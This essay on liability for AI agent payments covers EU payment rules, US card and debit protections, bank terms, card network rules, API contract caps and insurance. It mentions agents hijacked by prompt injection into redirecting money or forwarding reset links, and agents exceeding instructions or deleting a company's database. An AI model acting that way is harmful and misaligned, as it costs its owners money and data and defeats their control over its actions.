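The EU is replacing its directive with a Payment Services Regulation. National governments adopted their position in the Council on October 29, 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's economic affairs committee then approved the regulation 45 to 2, and Parliament provisionally scheduled a full vote for December 14. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the main refund rules are expected to apply between November 2028 and January 2029, so the current directive will govern payments for about two more years.

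The April 2026 text from the Council of the EU keeps the €50 limit and the exception for gross negligence. A bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence, it has 15 business days to refund her or explain its refusal. Evidence that she passed strong authentication doesn't necessarily prove she authorized the payment.

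Other provisions assign losses to whoever failed to act. If a bank has good reason to suspect that a payment is fraudulent and doesn't suspend it, the customer bears none of the loss unless she committed fraud herself. A bank must also refund customers deceived by a criminal posing as that bank, but not victims of romance or investment scams. Hosting companies that ignore reports of fraudulent content may have to compensate banks for some of these refunds.

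### Making the party that can prevent a loss pay for it

Limits like these are kinder to customers and can also reduce fraud. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, compared how banks in different countries treated customers who disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund customers unless they could prove them wrong. British banks could insist that their systems were secure and leave customers to prove otherwise, which was almost impossible. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard*, Anderson argued that this made British banks careless and led to a wave of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively.

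A platform might not invest in preventing misuse if its users bear the losses. Suppose an agent platform has 1 million users, and each year one in 1,000 loses $2,000 because an agent pays the wrong party, for a total of $2 million. A better approval screen, which individual users can't buy for themselves, would cost the platform $500,000 a year and prevent half of those losses. If users bear the losses, the platform spends $500,000 and saves no money, though it perhaps keeps some customers who would have left. If the platform bears the losses, it spends $500,000 to save $1 million.

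The card industry used the same reasoning to introduce chip cards. A criminal can copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card, but a chip produces a new code for each payment. Chips help only if issuers put them on cards and shops install terminals that read them, so each side had a reason to wait for the other. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) cites the EMV liability shift, which made the party that hadn't adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards.

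In the United States, the liability shift for chip cards reached most shops in October 2015. If a criminal copied a chip card's magnetic stripe and used the copy at a shop without a chip terminal, the loss generally fell on the shop's side. If the shop had a chip terminal but the issuer had never put a chip on the card, the issuer paid. The shift didn't cover card numbers typed into websites or change the cardholder's protection.

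A similar rule for agents could make API providers that don't check DPoP proofs bear the losses from stolen tokens after a set date. If a provider did check them but the credential broker couldn't produce them, the broker's operator would pay instead.

It is hard to find someone to impose the rule. Card networks can fine companies that break their rules, and merchants with too many chargebacks risk penalties or losing the ability to take cards. API providers and the makers of credential brokers have no such network. Governments could impose the rule instead, but they usually move more slowly. The EU first proposed its new payment rules in June 2023, and customers won't benefit from most of them until late 2028.

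### When the customer gives authority to someone else

The limits on a customer's loss apply only to unauthorized payments. If a cardholder lends her credit card to a relative who spends more than she allowed, she is liable until she tells the issuer that he may no longer use it. Regulation E has the same rule for debit cards. Its definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes one made by a person to whom the consumer gave access (eCFR), and the CFPB (2016) describes the consumer as "fully liable". A cardholder who promptly reports that a stranger stole her debit card and took $2,000 loses at most $50, but she can lose the full $2,000 if she lent the card to her brother for groceries and he took the money.

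The CFPB's examples are family members and coworkers, not software. The legal alert on Mondaq nevertheless describes it as largely settled that a customer who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows. The exceptions are when she had told the bank to stop accepting that party's payments and when the bank broke its own security procedures.

This reading seems right for an agent that makes a mistake. If an owner gives an agent her banking password to pay a $200 bill and it pays $2,000, the agent is in much the same position as her brother.

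Liability is harder to assign when a stranger uses hidden instructions to make an agent redirect its owner's money. Under the official comments on Regulation Z, a card transaction counts as unauthorized if a person initiated it through fraud. The owner could argue that the stranger did so, since she gave access only to the agent. The issuer could reply that the agent initiated the payment with her authority. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome could determine whether she loses $50 or $2,000.

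A credential broker doesn't clearly improve a bank customer's position when a credential is misused. She could say that she never gave the agent her password because the broker kept it, but the bank would probably point out that she gave it to the broker so that the agent could make payments.

A credit card holder can also use Regulation Z to dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, without claiming that the purchase was unauthorized. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect some customers to use this rule to get out of purchases they regret.

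The EU's new rules may be more favorable to the owner of a hijacked agent. Under the Council of the EU's April text, a payment isn't authorized if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent. This could cover a payment where hidden text made the agent change the payee, but courts can't test the argument until the regulation applies.

The regulation also covers payment initiation service providers, which are companies that start bank payments on a customer's behalf. Such a company may not change the amount or the payee. If a payment made through it is unauthorized, the customer's bank refunds the customer by the end of the next business day. The bank can then recover the money from the company if the company is liable, and the company has to prove that its part of the process worked properly.

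An agent developer operating under these rules would offer customers something close to card protection. But the protection would cover only payments, and a customer who gave the agent broad discretion might still have authorized a payment she dislikes.

### Banks change their terms

In October 2026, several American banks set their own rules for customers' AI agents. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab don't let outside agents use a customer's own login to act in accounts. Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's risk, and since November 24 its terms have treated every transaction an agent starts as authorized by the customer. Chase's new agreement, effective January 1, 2027, takes much the same approach to anything an agent does after a customer gives it access.

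These clauses may have less legal effect than they seem to, because a bank can't increase a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers by agreement. If a court decided that a hijacked agent's transfer was unauthorized under Regulation E, a clause defining it as authorized shouldn't remove the consumer's protection. If the court decided that the transfer was authorized, the bank wouldn't need the clause. The wording could still discourage customers from making a claim. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions but indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying.

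Banks have good security reasons to be cautious. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems, has all her permissions and leaves no separate record. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, warned that a criminal could use prompt injection to empty an account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

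Banks also have money at stake. An agent could move a customer's savings from an account paying about 0.1% to one paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn an extra $320 to $490 a year, mostly at her bank's expense. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

### What the card networks require and promise

Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance on agent purchases. According to the alert on Mondaq, Visa requires companies whose platforms let users buy through agents to register with the network. These companies must verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match what the user delegated and keep detailed records.

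A company that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but a customer can still sue it for exceeding her instructions. The rules should prevent some bad purchases and provide evidence about others. They don't entitle her to a refund when a genuine agent makes a poor choice.

American Express went further in early 2026 by promising to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers. It did not first have to persuade thousands of independent banks, because it issues many of its own cards.

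The value of the promise depends on what counts as an error. An agent that buys a $2,000 camera when its owner asked for $150 headphones has clearly made one. It is less clear whether an agent has made an error when it books a flight that meets all of the customer's stated conditions but leaves her one hour to clear customs, recheck her bags and catch her connection. The promise also covers only purchases, so it doesn't help a customer whose agent forwards her medical letters.

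### Whether AI providers should pay

By November 2026, people in government and finance were debating whether the companies behind agents should cover these losses. At a banking conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress in September that AI creators should be liable for what they build. But Treasury nominee Rebekah Jurata wouldn't take a position when a senator asked her who should pay for a rogue agent's transfer.

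Anderson's argument partly supports making the developer pay. The developer can retrain the model, add an approval step and, if it hosts the agent, check actions against the user's request. An ordinary user can't do much beyond choosing a different product or giving the agent less access.

But the developer isn't always the party best able to prevent the loss. Wagman lists others who might be responsible, including a user who gave ambiguous instructions, a merchant whose own agent extracted worse terms, and a platform that ranked the options. For API access, the responsible party might also be a provider that offers no permission narrower than the whole mailbox, or an operator who failed to restrict the broker's hosts. An owner who runs a freely available model on her own computer may have no commercial relationship with the model's developer.

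According to Lukka (2026) in *BFSI Summit*, Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, suggested that a customer might bear the loss if she failed to set suitable limits. If she gave clear consent and the agent went beyond it, he suggested, the regulated company responsible for the agent could pay.

Using the customer's settings to decide who pays would work well for spending limits. If a customer sets a maximum of $150 and the agent spends $2,000, nobody needs to argue about what she meant. It would work less well for preferences she never thought to mention. She may not know to rule out a one-hour connection until she misses a flight. A company could avoid paying by offering customers a long list of settings and blaming them for any they left blank.

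Wagman argues for deciding in advance who bears the loss, for instance by asking who can prevent the harm most cheaply. She doubts that the companies now writing agent payment standards will do this, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. The card networks, also private rule-makers, overcame this problem in the chip card liability shift, but they had power over both sides and weren't paying for the counterfeit fraud.

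### API contracts cap a different party's loss

API access has no general equivalent of Regulation Z's $50 limit on cardholder liability. Suppose a hostile message makes a customer's assistant run up $2,000 in charges at a cloud computing company overnight. This loss is as easy to measure as a card charge, but cloud companies usually hold customers responsible for activity under their own credentials. The customer can ask for a credit, and the company might grant one to keep her business. Paying the bill by credit card probably wouldn't limit her share to $50, because the company charged the card under an agreement she had accepted.

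A user whose AI assistant is hijacked is better off if the misuse ends in ordinary bank fraud. If the assistant forwards a password-reset link and a thief uses it to take $2,000 from her account, she has a strong claim that the transfer was unauthorized, because the thief made it himself, and Regulation E can limit her loss. That protection would come from her bank, though, and wouldn't cover anything else the thief did with her mail.

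Liability limits in software contracts cap how much the company pays. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A customer who paid $20 a month and lost $2,000 could recover at most $240, so she would bear at least $1,760 of the loss. Under Regulation Z, she would have borne at most $50.

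Google's 2021 terms for its APIs generally limited its liability to what the developer had paid for the API in the previous six months, which was nothing for a free API. The limit applied only as far as the law allowed, so consumer protection law could sometimes override it. Large companies can also negotiate better terms.

Even the $240 isn't guaranteed. The customer would have to show that OpenAI was legally responsible for her loss, whereas a cardholder doesn't have to show that her issuer did anything wrong. If the contract and statutes don't settle the matter, the lawyers on Mondaq expect a case-by-case decision based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In a dispute over $2,000, she could easily spend more on a lawyer than she would recover.

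A company planning to use agents can avoid some of this uncertainty by negotiating beforehand. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* advises companies to check who is responsible under their contracts if an agent is compromised, and whether they can get the agent's logs after a dispute. A contract could require the agent's developer to pay a fixed amount within 30 days of certain failures, but the owner of a personal mailbox has no realistic way to get such a clause.

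### Product liability and insurance

Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the customer can't prove negligence. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The harm it covers includes the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

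The directive could help an owner whose assistant deletes her family photographs, if she can show that the assistant was defective and caused a loss she can value. It wouldn't have helped the car rental companies that lost their bookings at PocketOS, because the bookings were business data. It also isn't meant to compensate people for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy alone, so it generally wouldn't cover a mistaken $2,000 transfer or a forwarded medical letter. American product liability law varies by state, but it too has traditionally dealt with injuries and damaged property.

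Insurance can cover some of the losses that these laws leave out. Many companies have cyber insurance, which can pay for investigating a breach and restoring data, or crime insurance, which can cover stolen money. Whether these policies cover a hijacked agent depends on their wording. If a policy requires unauthorized access to the company's systems, the insurer might argue that the agent's access was authorized.

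Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from policies other than cyber insurance. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A company with such an exclusion keeps its cyber policy, but that policy may not cover a particular mistake by an agent either.

New insurance policies also fill part of the gap. In 2025 the insurance company Armilla launched cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a security standard and audits. Such insurance could encourage prevention in the way Anderson described, since an insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to check an agent before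 covering it.

When a credential is misused, the agent's owner may have a contract claim, an insurance policy or a case under general law. A provider may also help voluntarily, as Railway did when it restored PocketOS's data. It is more useful to ask whether anyone owes the owner a known amount by a known date, without her having to prove fault, than whether she has any backstop at all.

A cardholder's protection comes much closer to passing this test. Contract and product liability claims generally fail it. American Express's promise might pass for a plainly mistaken purchase. An insurance policy could pass if it paid a fixed amount for a clearly defined event, but the owner of a personal mailbox is unlikely to have one.

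### Why business losses are harder to share

Nobody offers API customers the same protection as cardholders, perhaps for good reason. Card issuers can pool fraud losses fairly easily because each loss is modest and many customers share the total. Suppose each of 1 million cardholders has a one in 1,000 chance of losing $2,000 in a year, and the thefts are independent. The expected total is $2 million. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically varies from year to year, is only about $63,000. An issuer could collect a little over $2 from each customer and be fairly sure of covering the losses.

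Attacks on agents may not be independent. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance of one attack that works on 100,000 of the 1 million customers and costs each of them $2,000. The average loss is still $2 million a year, but an attack would cost $200 million at once. A fund that collected $2 million a year would need 100 years to pay for it. Agents built on the same model could well create this kind of risk, although attacks that work on one agent often fail on others.

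The size of each loss is also harder to predict. If an agent deletes a database, the company might lose anything from an afternoon's work to its entire business. An insurer would have to examine each company separately, and the companies that expected the worst losses would have the most reason to buy insurance.

This is a strong objection to promising to repay every loss, but card issuers don't promise that either. If a thief's $2,000 purchase uses up a cardholder's available credit and she misses a flight because she can't buy a ticket, Regulation Z limits what she owes on the card but doesn't cover the missed trip. Britain also caps its scam refunds. American rules for business cards and wire transfers let banks leave customers with much larger losses. The familiar card protection mostly covers consumers, whose losses are small enough to pool.

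An API provider could also offer limited protection against misuse. A cloud company could cap a consumer's liability for unauthorized usage charges at $50, since it already measures those charges and can stop them at any time. A mail host could promise $500 to the owner of a hijacked mailbox, which would cover some help with the cleanup without trying to value the emails. But the host would need to decide which mailboxes an attacker had hijacked, and it often couldn't tell from its own records.
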